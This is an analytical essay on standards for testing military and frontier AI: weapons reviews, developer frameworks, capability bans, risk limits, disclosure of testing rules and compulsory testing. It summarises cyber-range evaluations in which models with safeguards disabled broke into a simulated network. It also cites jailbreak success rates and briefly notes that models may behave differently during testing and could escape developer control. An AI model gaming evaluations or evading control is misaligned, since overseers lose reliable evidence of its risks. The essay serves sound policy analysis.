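The same output could be lawful for a different purpose. A resident picked at random has a 2 per cent chance of being a combatant, while a resident flagged by the program has a 28 per cent chance. This difference can help an analyst decide which files to read first. Reviewers attach conditions of use to a weapon, and a reviewer could reasonably use them to approve the program for sorting files but refuse it for nominating targets.

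For nine in ten flagged people to be combatants, with the program still finding 95 per cent of combatants, it could misclassify no more than about 1 civilian in 460. Alternatively, an analyst could check all 680 flagged people. If the analyst was also right 95 per cent of the time, about 205 people would remain on the list, and 88 per cent of them would be combatants. But this assumes that the analyst's mistakes are independent of the program's. An analyst who interprets the same phone records in the same way is likely to repeat the program's errors, and a reviewer should ask the ministry to measure how often that happens.

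### The developer's own framework

Civilian models have no equivalent of the rules on attacks, and in the American states with frontier AI laws, companies set their own safety standards. According to CSIS, the most demanding state proposals failed to win enough support, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

For example, OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber risk. According to OODA Loop, a model reaches that level if it can either independently develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out an entire attack on a tough target given only a high-level goal.

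When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it first concluded that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" (quoted in SiliconANGLE), and it later confirmed the rating. OpenAI handled the doubt cautiously by considering stricter treatment before it had proof that the model was dangerous.

The framework is less clear about how good the safeguards have to be. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5 per cent of requests still worked on Astra. If each attempt by a determined user independently had that chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. That figure overstates the danger, because OpenAI has other defences, including closer monitoring of accounts it considers risky.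 But no outside rule determines whether all these safeguards together are enough.

When a developer sets its own safety standard, it has to prove only to itself that its model is acceptable. Its safety concerns can still delay its work, as OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning showed. But outsiders have little means of checking whether the standard is strict enough. A company can also relax its rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause.

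### A list of forbidden capabilities

Legislators could instead list capabilities that no released model may have, much as states banned blinding laser weapons. The list might include designing a new pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Everyone would face the same rule, and no company could justify a listed capability by pointing to the model's commercial value.

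Applying such a list means deciding what counts as being able to do something. Two tests of OpenAI's latest models show how difficult that can be.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network, or cyber range, that the institute developed in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute had reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier range, which represented a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route into it, so a model has to find unintended weaknesses.

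GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

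The task was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The lack of defenders matters a good deal, because a security team might notice an intruder during five hours of activity and disconnect the affected machines. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring as one weakness of the simpler hacking puzzles the institute was moving away from. The harder range has not fully solved that problem.

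Testing without safeguards, however, was the right choice for measuring capability, because it shows what someone might get from the model by stealing it or finding a reliable jailbreak.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives a more mixed picture. Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware, using challenges graded easy, medium, hard and elite. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human ratings are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

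The British test would suggest that GPT-6 Astra was illegal if the law forbade any model that could "compromise a hardened corporate network", but the model would be allowed if the law forbade only those that could solve elite challenges. Legislators would need to name the test or describe the ability precisely, and update the description often. A list based on the institute's April 2026 range would be out of date by December.

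A strict list would also not account for safeguards and legitimate uses. The ability to find unknown flaws is valuable to the people who repair them. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's cyber security centre responded to the Zero Energy result by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now. Many of those organisations will want capable models to help them do so. A list works best when it covers abilities with hardly any defensive use, or when it sets the point at which a developer has to show that its safeguards are sufficient.

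The burden of proof depends on how the list is written. A few successful runs are enough for an authority to show that a model has a forbidden ability, but a developer who must show that its model lacks the ability can never quite prove it with failed runs, because a better prompt or more computing power might produce a success.

### A numerical limit on risk

A law could also state how much risk is acceptable, for instance a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 that a given use of the model ends in serious harm. American guidance for airliner design takes roughly this approach, accepting a catastrophic failure only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. Under such a law, the developer would normally have to show that its model's risk is below the limit.

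A numerical standard is clear, treats companies alike, and makes disagreements about acceptable risk explicit. However, it is hard to prove that a model meets it.

If a model fails at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for *p*, which gives about 3/*n*. They can then say with 95 per cent confidence that a model with no failures in *n* trials has a true failure rate no higher than this. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 1 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 474,000 in total.

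Even with that result, a model could still cause harm frequently. A model used a million times a day with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would fail ten times a day.

The cost of so many trials depends on their length. If each run cost as much and took as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run in Zero Energy, 300,000 runs would cost $15 million and take about 180 years one after another, or a little over two months on 1,000 networks at once. A company that spends billions on AI could afford this. Somebody would also have to check the results, but no team of people could read 300,000 records of five hours each, so the company would rely on AI graders, which also make mistakes.

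The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Rewording 300 questions a thousand times each produces 300,000 trials, but the extra trials will not reveal a weakness that none of the original questions touches. Trials can also differ from real use because users and attackers keep inventing new requests, and because models may behave differently during testing.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) presents a benchmark of how reliably models do elementary tasks. A model must succeed every time, across repeated runs and closely related versions of a task, whereas some other tests give credit for a single success in several tries. Models from several companies fail some tasks that are straightforward for people.

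A single-try score can hide this kind of unreliability. If a model answers a question correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right five times in a row only about 77 per cent of the time. The model would meet a legal standard of 95 per cent accuracy if the test counted single tries, but not if it counted runs of five correct answers.

The right measure depends on what the test is for. When testing for a dangerous ability, testers should check whether the model ever succeeds, because an attacker may need only one success in many attempts. Irregular does this in part of its assessment, where GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short tasks at least once. For a safeguard or a targeting program, testers should check whether it ever fails, since one failure may be enough to kill someone. If a supplier reports an average instead, a dangerous model looks less capable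 and an unreliable safeguard looks more reliable.

Aircraft engineers prove their billion-hour figure by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating the risk of the whole aircraft from its design, rather than by flying a billion hours. Nobody can yet do this for a neural network, because its parts have no separate, known functions. For now, a numerical limit is realistic for failures that are common enough to count, such as wrong answers or successful jailbreaks. A figure for the chance of a catastrophe would depend mostly on expert judgement, and a company's estimate could differ from its regulator's by a factor of a hundred even if both were made in good faith.

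### Proof of imminent catastrophe

A government might instead be allowed to intervene only when disaster is close. Anthropic included a standard of this kind in the draft federal bill that it circulated in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, summarises the conditions for blocking a model's release or use:

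- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and prove its case. Hashim explains that this case would have to be separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm to the public if the model stays available.

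Evaluators would register with the department but certify themselves, and the companies they assess could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, but Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that the 72 hours would start only when the assessment was complete. An evaluator who found the risk in the first week of a six-week assessment could therefore wait more than five weeks before telling the government.

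Anthropic's draft takes its damage thresholds from California's law, which uses them to define the risks that a company must assess and write about. In the draft, they would determine whether the government could act at all. A threshold that is sensible for deciding what a company should write about may be far too high for deciding when to stop the company.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defending the approach. Cimino argued that the government should have to meet a serious test in court because officials could abuse a power to halt models, but that the test must not be so strict that the government could never act in an emergency. Cimino compared the proposal with existing law on urgent workplace and chemical hazards, and accepted that it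 was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that those hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. The comparison also counts against the draft because American workplace safety law lets the government obtain a temporary court order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer, so work can stop before the parties argue about it. The order lasts at most five days. Mowshowitz wants a similar sequence for AI, in which the model is taken down first and the developer can then quickly challenge the decision.

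Anthropic's worry about abuse has some basis, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in June without a published safety test. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company protecting itself against a capricious executive branch, but also credits the draft with good provisions on security and on models that escape containment. The danger of an arbitrary order justifies requiring written grounds, a short time limit and a prompt hearing, but not making the government wait until a catastrophe is imminent.

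"Imminent" is a poor fit for AI. An inspector can see that a trench is about to collapse, but testers may know that a model can shut down a power grid without knowing whether or when anyone will ask it to. The government may not have evidence of a specific plot until hours before the attack, and a court order cannot recall weights that the developer has already published.

### How the burden of proof changes the result

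The table applies each standard to the software company's model from the earlier schedule, which the company wants to release. In tests, the model broke into a simulated power grid, and its safeguards withstood the testers' attacks.

| Standard | Who has to prove what | Likely decision on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own framework | The company satisfies itself that the model is within limits it chose | Release, if the framework counts safeguards |
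| List of forbidden capabilities | The authority shows that the model has a listed ability, or the company shows that it does not | No release, if the list includes attacks on power grids |
| Numerical limit on risk | The company shows that the risk is below the limit | No release until the company has far more evidence |
| Imminent catastrophe | The government persuades a judge that disaster is close | Release |

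The evidence is identical in every row. The decisions differ partly because showing that a model can do something dangerous takes much less testing than showing that it almost never will. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into Zero Energy at least 78 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Twelve runs without a safeguard failure would still leave open a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. A party that has to prove a model is safe will therefore usually fall short of certainty, while one that has to prove a harm is about to happen will usually do so too late to prevent it.

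A fairer rule would divide the burden of proof according to what each side can show. A public testing body would first have to show that a model has a listed dangerous ability, which takes few runs. The developer would have to show that its safeguards reduce the danger enough, using measured failure rates for common attacks and a reasoned argument about rare ones. If the two disagreed, the authority could suspend the release for a few days while a court considered the case, and the judge would weigh the harm from delay against the harm the model might do.

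Buchan likewise places the burden in a weapons review on the technical experts who vouch for the system. The weakness is that the experts, the reviewer and the future user may all work for the same ministry. According to the ICRC blog post, the committee that drafted Article 36 did not regard a state's finding as internationally binding, so other governments are free to disagree with it. To do so in an informed way, they need to know what standard the reviewer applied.

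## Whether states should have to publish their testing rules

Outsiders need some information about a government's reviews to judge them, but "publishing the rules" can mean several things. The defence ministry with the program that nominates targets, for example, could announce that it reviews such software. It could publish its procedure: which office does the review, at what points, on what evidence, and whether the minister can overrule it. It could publish its standards, meaning the law that reviewers apply and the test results they accept. Or it could publish the result for this program, such as that reviewers approved it for sorting files but refused it for nominating targets.

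| What the state publishes | What the public learns | What other states learn | What an adversary learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it reviews new systems | That the government says it does its duty | The same, with little to compare | Almost nothing |
| Its procedure | Who decides, when and on what evidence | Whether its method resembles theirs | Little, apart from which offices hold the test data |
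| Its standards | What a system has to achieve | How the state interprets the law | Sometimes a tactical limit it can exploit |
| The result for one system | Whether the system passed, and on what conditions | Whether to buy it or fight alongside it | Where and when the system is weak |

Test results are by far the most useful to an enemy. If a defense ministry announced that its machine-gun vehicle may fire autonomously only in good weather, the enemy would know to attack in the rain. Most standards give away much less. A limit on how often a system may misidentify civilians, for example, doesn't help a fighter in hiding. But if he learned that officers must watch a suspect for two minutes before approving a strike, he would know how often to move.

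### What states release now

Article 36 does not require a state to publish anything about its reviews. Article 84 of the same Protocol comes closer, since it obliges the parties to send one another the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the treaty. That arguably covers a formal regulation on weapons reviews, but a state that has never written down its procedure has nothing to send. Article 84 also does not require states to inform the public.

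Outsiders therefore rely mostly on voluntary disclosure. For the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) sent a questionnaire to the reviewing authorities and described the procedures of the United States, New Zealand and seven European countries. They wanted to let states show their commitment to the law, give governments facts for discussing best practice, and offer examples to states without a procedure.

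The answers show differences that a reader of Article 36 would not expect. In Belgium, a commission of six permanent members advises the chief of defence, who usually follows its findings but does not have to. In Germany, the legal assessment is binding unless somebody overrules it. In the Netherlands, the minister of defence makes the final decision, which binds the armed forces. Belgium's reviewers consider human rights law, especially the right to life, while Germany names humanitarian law as its primary criterion.

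Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany all treat the results of reviews differently from the procedures. Belgium does not classify its reviews but shows them only to people who need to know. The Netherlands applies the same rule to government employees, because the opinions contain operational details and manufacturers' proprietary information. Germany decides on access case by case.

Britain issued a statement on its weapon reviews in 2016, Australia's defence department released a guide in 2024, and Denmark has published its rules. But publishing a procedure does not necessarily make the standards clear. Ten years after the British statement, Sari and Evans still found remarkably little official guidance on how the law applies to military AI.

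France has proposed that states exchange information on their review procedures. This would help governments learn from each other, but developers and citizens would benefit only if governments also published what they exchanged.

### Whether publication builds trust between states

Goussac and Liivoja want states to be open about their review process, so that reviews can reassure other governments. A state might explain how it reviews systems, at what stages, and against which standards, while keeping the results and technical details confidential.

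They would have states publish what is in the second and third rows of the table, but not the fourth. This is a sensible place to draw the line because other states can compare procedures and standards. A bare announcement that a state conducts reviews gives them nothing to compare, and a careless government can make one as easily as a careful government can.

A government can publish an excellent procedure and then ignore it. Nothing in the SIPRI compendium rules this out, since the authorities were describing their own work. Publishing general figures about reviews would partly address the problem. For example, the Dutch authorities told SIPRI that they had approved very few weapons or ammunition types without conditions. This suggests that the lawyers don't simply approve whatever they review, and it reveals nothing about any particular weapon.

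Dutch reviewers warn the requesting office early if they are likely to refuse a request, so that the office can withdraw it or submit something else. A count of formal refusals would miss those cases and make the reviewers look more lenient than they are, so it would be better to count withdrawals as well.

### What developers and citizens could do with the rules

Developers gain the most from published standards. If the start-up from the earlier example wants to sell its target-nominating program to Germany, it can learn from the compendium that "means of warfare" includes objects that directly influence offensive or defensive capabilities. It can also learn that reviewers may examine dual-use products whose intended use clearly contributes to warfare, so it should expect a review. Reviewers will want a complete technical description, including the product's intended use, actual effects,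 reliability and remaining risks.

That is enough to start a file, but the engineers would still not know what to build. The German list omits training data and separate error rates for different groups of people. Germany's published legal criterion is a "sufficiently broad range" of realistic scenarios in which the weapon can be used lawfully, so the start-up would still have to ask how many wrongly nominated civilians are too many. If the ministry does not know either, publishing its rules will at least make that clear.

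Citizens need the standards as well. If a ministry published a rule that one in ten people nominated for attack could be a civilian, voters and members of parliament could object before the first strike. If it published only a list of the committees that review the system, they would have much less to argue about. They would still need the test results to check whether the ministry had followed its rule. A parliamentary committee whose members have security clearance could check the results on their behalf, as such committees do for intelligence services in several countries. This is second best to publishing the results, because the members could not tell the public what they saw, but it would give someone outside the ministry a chance to review them.

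### Security, training to the test and trade secrets

Security is a strong reason to keep most results secret, and a reason to withhold some standards, such as the two-minute rule. It is a poor reason to hide procedures, because an enemy gains little from knowing, for example, that a legal department chairs a committee. Britain, Germany and the United States have all described their procedures.

If reviewers find a weapon unlawful in every use, the state may not field it, so an enemy would learn nothing about the state's arsenal from the finding. Other governments considering the same purchase would benefit considerably from knowing about it. A government might hesitate to embarrass an ally's manufacturer, and the company might share less data next time. Even so, it is hard to justify letting the company sell the weapon to another buyer who doesn't know that one country has found it unlawful.

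Training to the test is a more serious problem for AI than for older weapons, since a developer can train a model on the same cases the examiner will use. Suppose a program wrongly classes 10 per cent of civilians as fighters. If the supplier obtains half the test cases and the program learns the right answers to them, the measured error rate will fall to 5 per cent. If the supplier obtains all the cases, the measured rate will fall to zero, though the program will be just as dangerous to civilians as before.

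The ministry can publish what it measures and the pass mark but keep the test cases secret, using fresh cases that the supplier has never seen. Suppliers will still concentrate on whatever the ministry measures. If that is the average error, they may neglect a small region where the program does badly. The ministry can reduce this problem by publishing separate limits for each region and reserving the right to test for other faults. Secret cases also make it hard for a supplier to challenge a mistaken result, so an independent expert should be able to inspect them in a dispute.

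Commercial secrecy protects only what belongs to companies. A supplier's test record may show competitors where its training data came from or how its software works, which is a reason to leave it out of a published result. But the state writes its own testing procedure and standards, and these need not contain anyone's trade secrets.

It would therefore be reasonable to require states to publish their testing procedures and most of their standards, but not test cases or tactical limits. Results should generally stay secret, except for outright refusals and overall figures.

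### The American framework for frontier models

Secrecy does more harm in civilian testing. In a weapons review, the government that writes the rules usually owns the weapon, and its staff can read the rules. Rules for commercial AI apply to developers outside the government, who cannot prepare for a test without knowing what it covers. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but the US government has not published its own framework for testing their models.

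The White House planned to give details of its AI framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The June executive order classifies the benchmark for cyber abilities and the threshold for coverage, which officials share with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order does not classify the framework itself.

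Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's two reasons: the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, with no oversight from Congress or the public, and this administration had retaliated against an AI company before.

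The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them even in part. It refused despite an agreement that the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An index describes what it withheld, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries:

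- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.
- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages long, is the record that the government says covers the legal authority for the framework. It relies on confidentiality here too.
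- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a covered model before release. The government says that it derived the names from the companies' confidential customer lists.

The last ground is the most convincing, because the messages concern particular models and contain commercial information. Withholding the classified benchmark, which the group had not asked for, is also easy to defend, since developers could train their models on its tasks if it were published. The case for withholding all seven pages of the framework is much weaker. Some lines may be sensitive, but a company needs to know who will examine its model, what it must hand over, and which models are covered. A government can also keep its lawyers' advice confidential and still name the statute it relies on for legal authority. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

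The secrecy has already left developers unsure what the rules cover. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework is said to cover closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined, so even the companies at the briefing may not have known which models were covered. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, did not know whether they could submit one. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

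Foreign governments are affected too. Conner asks in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with those governments. This matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other organisations asked President Trump to publish the White House's AI framework. The signatories range from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accept that the government may withhold some portions for security or confidentiality, but want the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They add that Congress needs the text while it writes its own rules. Goussac and Liivoja draw a similar line between what to publish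 and what to withhold for weapons reviews, except on operational details.

Few people would be confident that companies feel free to decline to take part in the framework after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. This weakens the government's best defense of secret rules, which is that the framework is voluntary and so nobody has to obey them.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

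An international duty to publish would most naturally come from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has led the work since 2017. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026).

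GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, provides that states "should" conduct legal reviews when they study, develop, acquire or adopt such weapons. It then encourages "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States", bearing in mind national security and commercial restrictions on proprietary information. "Practices" most naturally means procedures, and perhaps standards. The draft does not call for states to share results or make anything public. Other paragraphs call for reviews of significant modifications and for testing in realistic simulations, but contain no provision on sharing.

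Even this modest text caused a dispute, because it lists legal reviews among the things that states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". At the group's session in March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, pointed out that Article 36 already requires reviews and asked for the phrase to be deleted. The objection is sound for parties to the Protocol, since the wording could make a binding duty look optional. The United States accepts no such duty, so "should" may be the most that negotiators can get from it.

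The draft was provisional, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a later version dated 5 June 2026. According to a UN transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus in September. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls that report "heavily watered-down".

At the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which closed in Geneva on 21 November 2026, a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the conference works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In Løvold's account, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and in the early hours of the final day the delegates replaced it with "elaborate" and removed a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold favours new rules and is a critical witness, but there is no doubt about the outcome, which gives the experts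 until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

States will not decide whether the instrument is binding until the drafting is finished. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

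The Convention is therefore unlikely to produce a binding duty to publish review procedures before 2029, and any such duty would need the consent of governments that prefer voluntary exchange. Bruun and colleagues note that states could instead move the talks to the UN General Assembly or outside the UN, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That treaty requires its members to report every year on their stockpiles and mined areas, which shows that states will accept compulsory reporting about weapons. But those states had agreed to give up the weapons, and they may be much more reluctant to report on systems they intend to use. A government can also publish its own procedure without waiting for a treaty, as Britain and Australia have done.

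## Whether testing should be compulsory

A government that wants companies to test AI can ask them to, make them publish what they do, or forbid them to release anything without permission. People use "mandatory testing" for several of these policies, and an argument for a weaker one may not justify a stronger one.

### From voluntary tests to licensing

The table lists the main options from weakest to strongest. Under each, a duty-holder can comply on paper without learning much about its system.

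| Option | Who tests | After a failed test | How to comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer, or a public body that it invites | Whatever the developer decides | Make a promise too vague for anyone to check |
| Duty to publish | The developer, if anyone | Bad publicity; a penalty only for silence, lying or breaking its own framework | Publish a long framework that commits the company to little |
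| Duty to test oneself | The developer, or the state that wants the weapon | The law may require a correction; Article 36 specifies nothing | Choose easy tests and file the results |
| Independent testing | An outside body with access to the system | A report to an authority, which may order changes | Hire a lenient tester and give it little time |
| Licensing | Any of these, to an authority's standard | No release | Train the system to pass the test |

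Suppose the software company has never tested whether its model can break into a power grid. Under a voluntary system, it doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company. A duty to publish would make it disclose this. A duty to test its own model would make it run the test, but it could give the model a small computing budget and report that the attack failed. If the test had to be independent, the tester would set the budget instead. Under licensing, the company would also have to wait for an authority to accept the result.

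*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines approval regulation, the kind of licensing that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to medicines. The regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may take the next step. The tests and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other. The regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results for its decision, and the company tests more because the regulator usually wants more evidence than the company does. A company that plans more products also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

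Fines are a weaker incentive. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology companies treat them as "a budget line". California's maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which a software company with annual revenue of $600 million takes in about every 15 hours.

Licensing is also less unusual than its critics suggest. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes Anderljung and colleagues, who point out that air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking all require it.

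### The argument for compulsion

The case for a legal duty rests on four premises:

1. Some AI systems could cause grave harm.
2. Tests can find enough of the danger in time to act on it.
3. Developers who compete with each other will test too little if the choice is theirs.
4. A legal duty would change that at an acceptable cost.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted this argument only recently. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe the same problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which a government may entrench bad rules by acting early or leave people unprotected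 by waiting.

Amodei now thinks the risks are definite enough to justify binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Under these rules, a qualified third party would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable.

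Amodei runs a company that such a law would regulate and might also benefit, so the argument needs checking premise by premise.

### Whether the harm could be grave

Few critics of compulsory testing deny that AI can do harm. The better objection is that the harm a model does depends on more than its abilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If so, a test of the model alone measures only part of the danger. Others conclude that the law should regulate how models are used, not the models themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say supporters of this position want developers to be free to experiment without licences and extensive technical standards.

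Slow adoption by organisations delays the benefits of AI more reliably than it delays attacks. A hospital needs committees, training and contracts before it can use a new model, while a criminal gang needs only access. Yet many legitimate users are adopting AI quickly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks.

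The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Singer and colleagues note that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and in British tests OpenAI's latest models broke into a hardened network. For biological weapons and loss of control, the premise depends more on forecasts. Amodei writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. A duty to test for cyber abilities is therefore the best supported today, but a biological weapon could do so much harm that waiting for equally good evidence would be reckless.

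### Whether tests can find enough of the danger

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval work for medicines. The regulator can identify the product, usually a molecule, and the company responsible for it. It knows most of the possible harms, such as liver damage, and has established ways to measure how often they occur. It can see that a trial is under way, because hospitals, funders and statisticians take part.

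Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the product is hard to define, and that some harms are too unfamiliar for anyone to give them a meaningful probability. Harm may also spread from one place to another, and several organisations may have contributed to the system that caused it.

Even a narrow tool can pass its tests and fail in use. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) cites software that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software did well in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

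Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and how it performs on open-ended work. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. A regulator who relied on short, checkable tasks might overestimate how close a model was to automating AI research, one of the four dangers on Amodei's list.

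These are good reasons to distrust a certificate of safety, but weaker reasons to reject testing, because finding a dangerous ability takes much less evidence than ruling one out. The sepsis case counts against leaving tests to the seller. Researchers outside the company exposed the software's failure by checking it on real patients, which is what an independent testing duty would require.

Medicines regulators continue to oversee a drug after approving it. They can order further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label and withdraw the drug. An AI law could introduce similar powers before it required licences. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval regulation deserves serious consideration, but recommends that governments take several preparatory steps before applying it to frontier models.

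How reliable a test must be depends on the legal consequences of its result. Results from a mediocre test are good enough to publish if their limits are explained, and they may also justify a closer look by an outside tester. A rule that keeps a product off the market because of one score needs a much more reliable test, and nobody has one yet for most of the dangers on Amodei's list.

### Whether developers would test enough anyway

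In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argues that compulsory testing is unnecessary. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government's testing body, CAISI, examine models before release since 2024, and other leading developers agreed to do the same in May 2026. Voluntary arrangements also need no new law and can change as quickly as the technology.

The best evidence on how companies keep such promises comes from commitments they made to the White House from 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside testers to attack its models. They searched for public evidence from each of the 16 companies, up to the end of 2024.

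On average, the companies met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, meeting four (13 per cent). The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, each scored at least 60 per cent overall.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything, and that a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Apple joined only five months before the cut-off date. Some of the commitments also made little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models.

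The study shows that outsiders could confirm only about half of the companies' promises more than a year after most of the companies made them. It doesn't show that the companies broke the rest. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor them. This directly supports a duty to publish, but only indirectly supports any stronger requirement.

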